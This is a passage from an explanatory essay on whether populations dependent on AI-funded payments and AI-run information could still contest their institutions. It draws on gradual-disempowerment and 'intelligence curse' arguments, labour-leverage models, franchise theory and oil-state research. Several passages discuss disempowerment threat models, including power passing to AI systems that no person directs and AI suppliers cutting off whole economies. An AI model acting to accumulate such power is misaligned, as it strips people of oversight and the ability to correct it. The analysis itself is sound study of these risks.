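# Can people still contest AI-controlled institutions when their income and information depend on them?

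## What the question is and where it comes from

Capacity to contest means a population's practical ability to refuse, correct or replace those who govern it, through votes, courts, strikes, protest or non-cooperation. Several writers on AI have asked whether that ability would survive if AI systems did most of the paid work. Most people would then live on payments from the owners of AI systems, or from states that tax those owners, and would learn about the world through AI systems run by the same few owners or states. They could be comfortable and still have no practical way to make their government respond to their demands.

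Suppose a household of three in such an economy gets all its income as a monthly payment from a public fund that taxes AI companies. Its news comes from an AI assistant that one of those companies runs. The regional health authority turns down the mother's request for an operation, and the family thinks the decision is wrong. The authority is an AI-controlled institution, meaning a public or private body in which AI systems make or carry out most decisions, whoever owns those systems.

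On its own, the family can appeal, though another AI system at the same authority may read the appeal. It can sue if it can afford a lawyer on its monthly sum. It can ask the assistant whether other patients have had the same refusal, but it can't easily tell whether the answer is complete. Together with a few thousand other patients, it could fund a court case, march, or make the refusals an election issue. They can't strike or withhold income tax, because they have no employer and pay no income tax. A boycott would have little effect if the companies sell mostly to each other. People may also be afraid to march against the institutions that provide their monthly sum.

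For a complaint like this to change anything, people need a motive to resist, which means knowing that something is wrong and thinking it worth the risk of objecting. They need the means to coordinate, so that they can find each other and act at the same time. They also need leverage, which is whatever a group can withhold that the other side needs, such as labour, taxes, military service or consent. People can lose any one of these and still have the others. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a strike by US dockworkers who wanted a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but they won protections against fully automated equipment. If the cranes had already run themselves, the dockworkers could have been just as angry and well organised, but their strike would not have stopped the ships.

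### Rents, rentier states and co-optation

In economics, a rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. If a barrel of oil costs 15 dollars to pump and sells for 70, the owner of the field collects a rent of 55 dollars. A company with the only AI system able to do an accountant's work could charge almost an accountant's salary for it, however little the system cost to run. If five equally good systems were on sale, competition would push the price down towards cost and customers would get most of the gain. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect the scarcity to last, because advanced AI requires immense capital and will be in the hands of a few labs, states, and suppliers of chips and electricity. This forecast about market structure could be wrong even if AI does replace most workers.

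A rentier state, typically an oil exporter, gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its own population. The Intelligence Curse puts oil at about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway and counts both as rentier states, although 30% is less than the definition suggests. The concept matters here because, in theory, a government that can fund itself from oil has less reason to bargain with its citizens. How well the history of oil states supports that theory is a separate question.

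Co-optation means giving people benefits so that they do not oppose those in power. A ruler with oil money can co-opt the public or ignore it. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource rents per head and decades under a single autocrat. Oman's ruler expanded public services quickly, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how much of a threat the ruling elite sees in the population. If they are right, a co-opted population still has some leverage, because rulers have no reason to buy off people who can't cause trouble, and neglect would be a worse sign than co-optation.

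### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the worry. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could happen without anyone planning it. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk instead concerns sudden events, such as an AI system seizing power or a criminal misusing one.

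Kulveit and colleagues start their argument about states by asking why governments serve their citizens at all. Elections are the visible reason, but they think the state's dependence on its citizens may matter more. A state needs people to run its economy and offices, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictatorships also depend on people, because they need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

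AI then removes the state's dependence on its citizens. Once AI systems produce most of the output and their profits supply most of the tax revenue, a government has less to gain from an educated and productive public. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons let it keep order with fewer police and soldiers, who might refuse orders. AI systems that draft, interpret and apply the law replace officials who used their own judgement. All of this can happen without cancelling elections. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to continue but count for less, partly because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them and carry out policy, and partly because ignoring voters would harm the state less than it used to.

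Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, moves the problem from the economy to the state, because "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". People who have lost their wages come to depend on the government for income, while the government no longer relies on their taxes and so has less reason to answer to them. For the family in the example, a monthly payment replaces the wage, but the government can withhold it.

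Competition makes the process hard to stop. A firm that keeps people in charge risks losing to one that doesn't, and a country that doesn't use AI in its economy or army risks falling behind its rivals. So the process can continue even if most of those taking part would rather it didn't.

This argument is conceptual and has historical support, but nobody has tested it directly. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the role of dependence on people is hard to recognise because no one has seen a society without it. Being needed also does not always bring rights. Landowners who needed the labour of serfs tied them to the land and gave them no vote. A regime's dependence on its people seems to limit how badly it treats them, because it damages itself if it treats them badly enough.

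Retired people seem to be a counterexample to the argument. Many live largely on public pensions and have no job to strike from, yet governments are wary of angering them. But they vote in large numbers and live among working relatives whose taxes the state still needs, so it is doubtful that their influence would carry over to a society in which nearly everyone is in their position.

### The intelligence curse

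Drago and Laine's essays, published in April 2025, three months after *Gradual Disempowerment*, raise a similar worry by comparing AI to oil. They argue that powerful actors, meaning states, companies and other large organisations, look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening revolt. If AI replaces labour, people stop bringing in money, and powerful actors lose the incentive to invest in them, as rulers of some oil states have. They call this the "intelligence curse". They expect it to be stronger than the oil version because an oil state still needs some workers and soldiers, and has a reason to build up other industries since its oil, unlike AI, will run out one day.

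Kulveit and colleagues suppose that redistribution might happen and worry about its effect on politics. Drago and Laine doubt that it would happen, because a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone) could fall behind states that didn't. They therefore expect most people to depend on charity at best.

That prediction looks weaker for a democracy, where the people losing their wages are also voters. Dorrell notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, among others, have endorsed a basic income. Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. But their doubt still matters if the payment arrives, because a payer who had no economic reason to start paying has none to continue.

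They also differ over who would be in charge. Drago and Laine mostly picture human owners and officials keeping the gains, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues allow that power could pass to AI systems that no person effectively directs, which would make it unclear whom a protest movement could bargain with.

The proposed remedies follow from these accounts. Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people economically useful, wide access to AI, and institutions closer to the public. The essay on the social contract in The Intelligence Curse describes incentives as a strong pull that culture and institutions can resist for a time, and that choosing different technologies could redirect. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening democratic processes, but write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

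### How far dependence has gone by December 2026

In the United States, employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The annual share is on course to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929. Workers' share of nonfarm business output, a separate measure, was 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

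Neither number measures dependence on AI. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay; the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly compensation rose 1.0% over the year after inflation. Most of the fall also happened before current AI systems existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the nonfarm share from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, with most readings since 2010 between 54% and 57%. Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how statisticians record business income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

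The evidence on jobs is mixed, and the clearest changes are among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026, finds no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% from November 2022, while it grew about 10% for people of the same age in less exposed work. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

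Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

French evidence suggests the same, but less strongly. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

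Governments still depend on taxing people's work. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK. Taxes on companies of every kind made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. The Intelligence Curse proposes using this breakdown to judge whether the curse is taking hold, with the sign being that rich countries' revenues start to look like those of resource exporters. By that measure, the curse has barely begun, and no country yet depends on AI rents for its revenue.

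The question is therefore whether people could still contest the institutions that govern them if most came to live on such payments. Nobody can observe the answer yet, so the evidence has to come from analogies with oil states, existing cash benefits, controlled media and protest under surveillance. Each analogy is incomplete. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, for example, and people who live on benefits today share a country with workers whose taxes pay for them.

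### What to check

Leverage is the first thing to check when judging a particular country or scheme, because people with nothing to withhold depend on goodwill, however well they organise. The other checks affect one another. For instance, a guaranteed income protects people less than it seems to if they can't find out that their neighbours have lost theirs.

- What would the owners of AI systems and the state still need from the public?
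- How have people fared politically in states that live on oil, and do they watch over public money that never came out of their own pockets?
- Do the benefits quieten people, or free them to act?
- Who controls what people learn from AI systems?
- Can people still organise when the authorities can watch them do it?
- Do the rules stop anyone from using the income as a threat, protect independent information and the means to organise, and give people a working way to overturn automated decisions?
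- Does the whole arrangement hold up in a trial, before people have to rely on it?

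## Check what the owners and the state would still need from the public

Over the past two centuries, people have gained leverage by withholding their work, taxes, military and police service, purchases, and acceptance of a government's right to rule. Automation weakens some of these sources of leverage sooner than others, and sometimes shifts the leverage to someone else.

### Labour

Workers have won political rights as well as wages by striking, because production could not resume without them. In Sweden, a demonstration strike preceded the 1909 reform that brought universal male suffrage to one chamber of parliament. Workers' protests in November 1918 then alarmed the Conservatives into accepting full democracy (Acemoglu and Robinson, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, 2000).

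In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) models what human work would be worth if AI systems could do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines, and the supply of computing power kept growing. Wages don't fall to zero in his model, because computing power is scarce and has other uses. But no employer will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. If the computing for an hour of bookkeeping costs 20 dollars, a bookkeeper can earn at most 20 dollars an hour.

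Good wages are a poor sign of leverage. Restrepo shows that total wages could be higher than before AI as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, though competition for land or energy could undo this. Labour's share of the economy would still collapse. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 10 units of computing power, and the economy also has 90 units of computing power. People then account for a tenth of output. If computing power grows to 990 units, they account for a hundredth, although nobody's pay has fallen. A general strike would have cut output by 10% before this growth, but would cut it by only 1% afterwards. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in the world he models "we would not be missed".

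Some jobs would probably stay with people. In the model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, policing and national security. People may keep work that doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow, such as hospitality, the arts and judging court cases. A strike by waiters would be a nuisance. Judges also matter little to growth, but they matter a great deal to a family appealing against a refused operation.

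Some workers could also gain leverage before they lose it. If AI learns different tasks at very different times, Restrepo expects workers whose tasks it can't yet do to earn large wage premiums and then suddenly lose them. Electricians who wire data centres might have more bargaining power in those years than electricians have ever had. But there would be few of them, and they might well use that power to protect their own jobs, as the US dockworkers did.

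Meanwhile, AI suppliers would gain the power to stop production. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) warns that the leading AI companies could cut off a country whose economy runs on their systems, which would be equivalent to a national strike. He presents this as part of an unlikely worst case, and the scenario depends on a few companies staying well ahead of cheaper rivals.

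### Taxes

Charles Tilly's account of European states, which Kulveit and colleagues rely on, is largely about war. Rulers needed money to fight, and the people who had it resisted handing it over, so rulers conceded assemblies, legal protections and some say over spending. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi described how this bargain works in ordinary tax collection. No state can afford to force every taxpayer to pay, so it relies on what Levi called quasi-voluntary compliance. People pay partly because they fear penalties, and partly because they believe that the government keeps its side of the bargain and that others are paying too. When enough people stop believing this, collecting the tax becomes very expensive. The British government gave up its poll tax, a flat charge on each adult, after millions refused to pay it.

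If a state instead collects most of its revenue from a dozen AI companies, it needs the cooperation of a dozen boards. Carvalho expects income tax receipts to fall just as more people need welfare payments. Governments would then be forced to strike a deal with the AI sector that gives the companies considerable power over what the state pays for. Countries outside the United States would be in an even weaker position, because an American AI company could shift its profits to a tax haven by charging its local subsidiaries to use its intellectual property.

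People would still pay sales taxes, but with money the state had given them. Suppose the state pays a household $2,000 a month and collects $300 back in sales tax. If the household stops spending, it withholds $300, but the government could cut its payment by the same amount.

### Soldiers and police

Levi made a similar argument about military service in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997). Citizens were more willing to serve when they thought the government was fair and others were doing their part.

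Soldiers who refuse orders can bring down a government within days. In Petrograd in early 1917, troops mutinied after being ordered to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Acemoglu and Robinson describe revolts by army units in Germany in 1918–19, when the old elite accepted a democratic republic to prevent a revolution. But the refusal has to spread. In Beijing in 1989, the commander of the 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators. The authorities arrested him, and the army cleared the streets under other officers. A ruler can survive some disobedience if enough people still obey, and automation reduces the number of people who must obey.

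Armed forces still depend on people in late 2026, though the United States is reorganising its own around drones. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November schedules the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if no law passes in time.

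The Army has created its own autonomy command, according to Demarest's *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (2026). Myers and Tucker report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that each of the other services will also set up a component command. The Pentagon wants AI-driven systems that cost less than conventional weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

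These plans are for fighting other armies, and they still involve soldiers. One of the memo's deadlines is for new career fields for people who work with robots. Drones also need mechanics and suppliers, any of whom could refuse to help. So the reorganisation doesn't let the US government put down a protest movement without human help, although large numbers of cheap autonomous systems are one of the things it would need to do so.

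International rules on autonomous weapons are at an early stage. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it would be legally binding. Rules for armed conflict also wouldn't necessarily stop a government from using the same weapons on its own streets. To judge that risk, one would have to know how many people must agree before the government can use force at home and which orders its AI systems would refuse. What the systems would refuse depends on rules about the loyalty of government AI.

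### Buyers

Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's buses for more than a year from December 1955. They had made up most of the passengers, so the bus company lost much of its income, but it took a Supreme Court ruling to end segregation on the buses. Consumers as a whole seem to have even more power, since their spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Kulveit and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that human wants still steer the economy.

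That spending comes mainly from wages, which employers pay because they need the work. If the money came from taxes on AI companies instead, boycotting one company would still hurt it, because its customers would buy from a rival. But a boycott of all the companies would achieve much less than it would today, because they would lose only money they had first paid in tax, and they would keep the goods. Buyers therefore have leverage mostly where several companies compete for them, and very little over a single supplier of something they need.

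Households' share of total demand could also shrink while their living standards rise. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people keep substantial purchasing power but AI companies increasingly trade with each other, for example to build computing infrastructure. A company that earns 5% of its revenue from households can survive a boycott that would have bankrupted it when they provided 70%.

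### Legitimacy

A government has legitimacy when people accept its right to rule. Withdrawing that acceptance can be powerful, but it usually works through the other kinds of leverage. In Serbia in 2000, Slobodan Milošević tried to stay in power after losing an election. Coal miners went on strike, crowds stormed the parliament, and most of the police stood aside. Milošević conceded the next day. If machines had run the mines and policed the streets, the same number of Serbs could have rejected his claim to victory and had far less effect.

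Rulers who face real elections need majority approval, even if they need nothing else from the public. AI may make that approval easier to get. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority support to act and can pay to change public opinion. A single elite has an incentive to divide the public, presumably because a nearly even split is easy to tip either way, and it does so faster as AI lowers the cost of persuasion. With two competing elites, polarization could rise or fall, since each may prefer a united public that its rival would find hard to win over. These results are theoretical and not based on data, but they suggest that a government could still need the public's consent after the public has lost the ability to refuse it.

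### Why elites gave people the vote

People could lose most of this leverage and still have the vote, so it matters why they got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elites of nineteenth-century Europe extended it to prevent revolution, even though the new voters could then tax them. Earl Grey, who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Parliament was largely hostile to further reform in the quiet 1850s, but it passed a second act in 1867, after an economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

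Acemoglu's lecture slides *Institutional Change and Democratization* (2019) give a simple version of the theory. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of all income. A revolt would permanently destroy a share μ (mu) of output and leave the rest to the poor. The poor as a group would then have 1 − μ of today's output instead of 1 − θ, so a revolt would make them better off when θ is greater than μ.

The figures below take total income as 100. They are only illustrative, and nobody has measured μ.

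| Situation | θ | μ | Income of the poor without a revolt | Income of the poor after a revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| The owners' share rises, and nothing else changes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Automated policing also raises the cost of a revolt | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 |

Before automation, the threat of revolt is credible because the poor would gain 10. If automation only made the owners richer, the threat would grow, since the poor would have less to lose and could take more. The threat disappears in the last row because the cost of a revolt has risen more than inequality has. In Acemoglu's model, the elite can then stay in power without repressing anyone, sharing any income or extending the vote.

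Every revolt in the model succeeds, so μ has to reflect the risk of failure as well as the share of the economy a revolt would destroy. A μ of 0.95 therefore doesn't require police robots to destroy 95% of an economy. Suppose a revolt would destroy half of output if it succeeded and leave the poor with nothing if it failed. With θ at 0.9, revolting would be worthwhile for the poor only if the chance of success were above one in five. Surveillance and automated policing that cut the chance to one in twenty would end the threat without destroying anything. The rebels might also capture very little. Acemoglu and Robinson note that some assets, such as people's skills, are harder to seize than others, and the same would be true of an AI system that its owner could switch off from another country.

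Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave people the vote rather than money because the threat of revolt comes and goes. In the first row of the table, suppose that a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, and that the elite offer the poor an extra 15 in that year. The poor would then have 55, more than the 50 they would get by revolting. But they know the extra money will stop once the danger has passed, so they can expect only about 41.5 a year on average, and they revolt. If they have the vote, they can award themselves the 15 every year, and they no longer gain by revolting. The elite lose more in tax than they would through occasional handouts, but much less than in a revolution.

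If the poor could revolt in more than two years out of three, payments alone would keep them quiet, because the elite would have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. For people who expect to lose their leverage to AI, it follows that a lasting right is worth more than a generous payment, and that they would do better to bargain for it while employers and governments still need them.

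Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for assuming that a group will act whenever doing so is in its interest. Each person may prefer to stay at home and let others take the risk, so even a large gap between θ and μ may produce no revolt. The historical evidence for their theory comes mainly from four European countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe the American evidence as more mixed. They argue that other explanations, such as Enlightenment ideas and competition between parties, fit the timing and the election results less well.

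They also assume that elites can't take the vote back. In a later paper, *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson point to many military coups in Latin America that aimed to reduce redistribution. This assumption matters most for AI, because people in democracies already have the vote, and the worry is that they will lose it or that it will stop having any effect. They wouldn't automatically lose it if the original reason for granting it disappeared, because political parties, courts and habit all make it hard to exclude people who already vote. But part of the difficulty is how those people would respond. Carvalho argues that AI would weaken this deterrent, and with it elites' support for democracy, by making industrial disruption and revolt less dangerous to them.

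### The case from pensions and disability benefits

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to old, disabled and destitute people, whose labour has little market value. Leverage therefore can't be the only reason people receive support, and Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to assume that support would end along with the need for workers. In their account, each rich person keeps paying taxes because everyone else's taxes fund a legal system that would make him pay if he cheated, so the recipients don't have to threaten anyone.

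A richer economy strengthens their argument. If output grew tenfold, giving everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of it, so the owners would have less to gain by stopping the payments. And people with little economic leverage have sometimes won more than money. In April 1977, more than a hundred disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly four weeks, until the government signed rules against disability discrimination in programmes it funded. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute votes for women in Britain mostly to changing social values, because the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution. They add that these votes had little effect on how much the rich paid to the poor. Elites may follow their values more readily when they have little to lose, and they could lose a great deal from a vote that controlled the income from AI.

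Pensioners' working relatives have their own reasons to defend pensions. They would have to support their parents if the state cut the payments, and they expect to be old one day themselves. Working people also defend disability benefits partly because anyone can become disabled. Once these workers lose their jobs too, the cost falls on the owners of AI systems, who have no comparable reason to expect ever to live on a basic payment.

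Pensioners can also say that they paid in. The first generation to lose its jobs to AI could say the same, and add that its writing and work helped train the systems. Its grandchildren could say neither, so they would have to base their claim on citizenship or on a legal right that the first generation had secured for them, such as a share in a public fund.

Trammell and Ho don't think goodwill among the wealthy is enough, because some shock or renegotiation could upset an arrangement that depended only on it. They discuss stronger guarantees, up to devices that would let citizens switch off some of the capital. The transfers are better evidence of income than of the capacity to contest institutions, since autocrats such as Oman's have paid for public services too.

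That leaves the vote, which would still exist in a country where nobody worked. It protects pensioners today because ignoring an election would be dangerous for a government. Civil servants and soldiers might refuse to obey it, and workers and taxpayers could make the country very hard to run. Once AI does most paid work, workers and taxpayers will have little to withhold, and the protection the vote gives will depend mainly on whether a government still needs human officials, judges and police officers to carry out its orders.

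## Weigh the evidence from states that live on oil

For about fifty years, oil-rich governments have needed their people's taxes less than other governments have. Their history is the closest thing to a test of what AI rents might do to politics, and political scientists disagree about how to interpret it. Most of the evidence suggests that oil money has helped autocracies survive since about 1980. The evidence that it undermines existing democracies is weaker.

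### Where the theory came from

In a 1970 study largely about Iran, the economist Hussein Mahdavy gave "rentier state" its present meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi added in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani, that the money goes straight to the state and that only a few people produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. An oil exporter in the Gulf fits this description, but a coffee exporter doesn't, because many thousands of farmers grow the coffee and buyers mostly pay them rather than the treasury.

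In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) drew three mechanisms from this literature. Under the "rentier effect", a government with oil money keeps taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends. It also buys support with jobs, services and favours, as Gulf rulers did in 2011, and it can stop independent groups from forming. The political scientist Kiren Chaudhry wrote that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions and set up others that served the state.

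Under the "repression effect", people in oil states want democracy as much as anyone else, but their rulers can spend more on repressing them. The "modernization effect" depends less on rulers' choices. In most countries that grow rich, people move into specialised jobs and get more schooling, which makes them better at organising and gives them skills to bargain with. Oil can raise a country's average income without most of its people making these changes.

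Writers who compare AI to oil rely mainly on the rentier effect, and specialists disagreed about it even for the Middle East. John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. He wrote that heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, without creating pressure for democracy. But Laurie Brand argued that Jordanians pressed harder for representation in the 1980s after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad had fallen. Experiments on individual taxpayers can test the link between taxation and demands for accountability more directly than national histories can.

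### The first worldwide test

Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each state from 0 (a complete autocracy) to 10 (a full democracy). He then ran a regression to estimate how the score varies with oil when other factors stay the same. He measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP. The other factors were exports of other minerals, income per head, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the year, and the state's score five years earlier.

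A country's score was about a third of a point lower five years later for every ten percentage points of GDP that came from fuel exports. A country whose fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, would lose 1.5 points. That is a substantial loss, but most of the gap between Norway and Saudi Arabia must have other causes.

Oil did more harm in poor countries. In the model, a country of 20 million people that discovers a field worth $10 billion a year loses 0.93 points if income per head is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect, which fits the theory because they bring the state little rent.

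The evidence on the mechanisms was weaker, and Ross called it "suggestive, not conclusive". Countries that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so low taxes might explain some of the harm but probably not most of it. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but military personnel didn't make up a larger share of their workers. Countries with more people in industrial jobs were more democratic, but the evidence that oil kept people out of such jobs was weak.

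### Comparing each country with itself

Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil. Ross could adjust for income and religion, but nobody can list or measure every difference that might matter. Economists often handle this with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline. Anything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial past, then drops out of the comparison. This lets economists test whether a country becomes less democratic relative to its own baseline when it gets more oil money, rather than whether oil-rich countries are less democratic than others.

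Suppose country A always gets 40% of its GDP from oil and always scores 2, while country B has no oil and always scores 8. Comparing them makes oil look very harmful. With fixed effects, neither country provides evidence about oil's effect, because neither changes. If country C's oil share rises from 10% to 30% while its score stays at 5 and scores elsewhere stay flat, that counts as evidence that oil does no harm. Fixed effects therefore rule out many false explanations, but they also discard much of the evidence from rich autocracies that never change, which are the countries the theory was meant to explain.

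Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil in his data stopped being statistically significant once he added fixed effects. Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this the centre of their criticism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They also pointed out that a country's reliance on oil depends on more than geology. A dictator who ruins every other industry leaves the country more reliant on oil, so the reliance may be a result of bad government.

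Haber and Menaldo built a dataset going back to 1800 and looked at changes within countries. They found no sign that growing reliance on resources made countries more authoritarian, and many of their tests pointed to "a resource blessing". They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. In eight of them, democracy declined as resource income rose, as the theory predicts. In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

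### Before and after the governments took the money

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's own data and model. They objected that the country-by-country comparison had no control group. Many of the 53 countries did become more democratic, but countries without oil moved further and faster, so the gains are poor evidence that oil doesn't hinder democracy.

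They also objected to the use of two centuries of data. No country produced any oil before 1860, and the first to produce $100 worth per person in a year was Mexico, in 1918. Only four countries had reached that level by 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. One study that Andersen and Ross cite puts the governments' share of the profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. If the harm comes from governments having the money, it can't show up in the data for most of the years since 1800.

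The table gives the chance that a country became democratic in any one year.

| Period | Oil income per person that counts as a producer | Countries below that level | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | over $100 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | over $100 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1981–2002 | over $500 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Before 1981, oil made no difference to whether autocracies became democracies. Afterwards, autocracies without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers and nearly five times the rate of major producers. The annual chance was 3.70% for those without much oil, 1.56% for oil producers and 0.74% for major producers. At those rates, the chance of becoming a democracy at some point in 22 years would be 56%, 29% and 15% respectively.

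The yearly rates are raw comparisons, open to the same criticism as other comparisons between countries. But Andersen and Ross also found a negative effect after about 1980 when they used fixed effects. The size of that effect is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984.

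They think control of the rents let autocrats withstand the wave of democratisation that swept other countries in the 1980s and 1990s, but say they cannot prove it without better data on nationalisation. Another change at about the same time could be partly responsible. For instance, the United States committed itself in 1980 to defending the Gulf, where several of the largest producers are.

### Missing data and a second challenge

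Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop any country-year with missing data. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, calculated that the main analyses in this debate had dropped on average more than 40% of their usable observations. He re-ran them with multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values predicted from the rest of the data, repeats the analysis with each set of values, and combines the results so that they reflect the uncertainty about the missing data.

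Both early results changed when Lall filled in the missing data. Ross's 2001 analysis had left out many autocracies with little or no oil, which made oil look more harmful to democracy than it was. With those gaps filled, the estimated effect shrank by more than three quarters, and it was no longer statistically significant once Lall allowed for differences between regions. Haber and Menaldo's main analysis had left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become a democracy. With those included, oil no longer appeared to help democracy. Andersen and Ross's estimated effect for the years after 1980 remained and grew larger.

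Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on democracy in 61 oil-producing countries between 1974 and 2008. They tried three measures of democracy, let the effect of oil differ between countries, and separated lasting effects from yearly fluctuations. Limiting the data to the years after 1980 made little difference. When they re-ran Andersen and Ross's model on those years alone, the effect of oil became positive.

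This last test is less damaging than it seems. It uses only the later years, so it compares each country with its own average after 1980. A state with a steady oil income would add almost nothing to the result, even if it had stayed autocratic while its neighbours became democracies. Blanco and colleagues also had to drop nine countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, from one of their three measures because those countries' scores never changed. They acknowledge that the theory is about differences between countries, and say they know of no method that captures these differences while also ruling out hidden causes.

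So both findings could be right. An oil state doesn't reliably become less democratic as its oil income rises, but since about 1980 oil states have been slower than others to become democracies. Blanco and colleagues also cite Anar Ahmadov's statistical summary of 29 earlier studies, which found a small negative effect overall, a somewhat larger one in the Middle East and North Africa, and a positive one in Latin America. One explanation for Latin America is that oil money made wealthy elites less afraid that a democracy would tax them heavily. Elites who own AI companies would still have reason to fear heavy taxes, because the money to pay everyone would have to come from them.

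### Keeping autocracies in place and undermining democracies

Oil rents could keep an autocracy in power that would otherwise have fallen, or they could turn a democracy into an autocracy. The second danger matters most to people who can already vote. A single score for how democratic a country is doesn't distinguish between the two.

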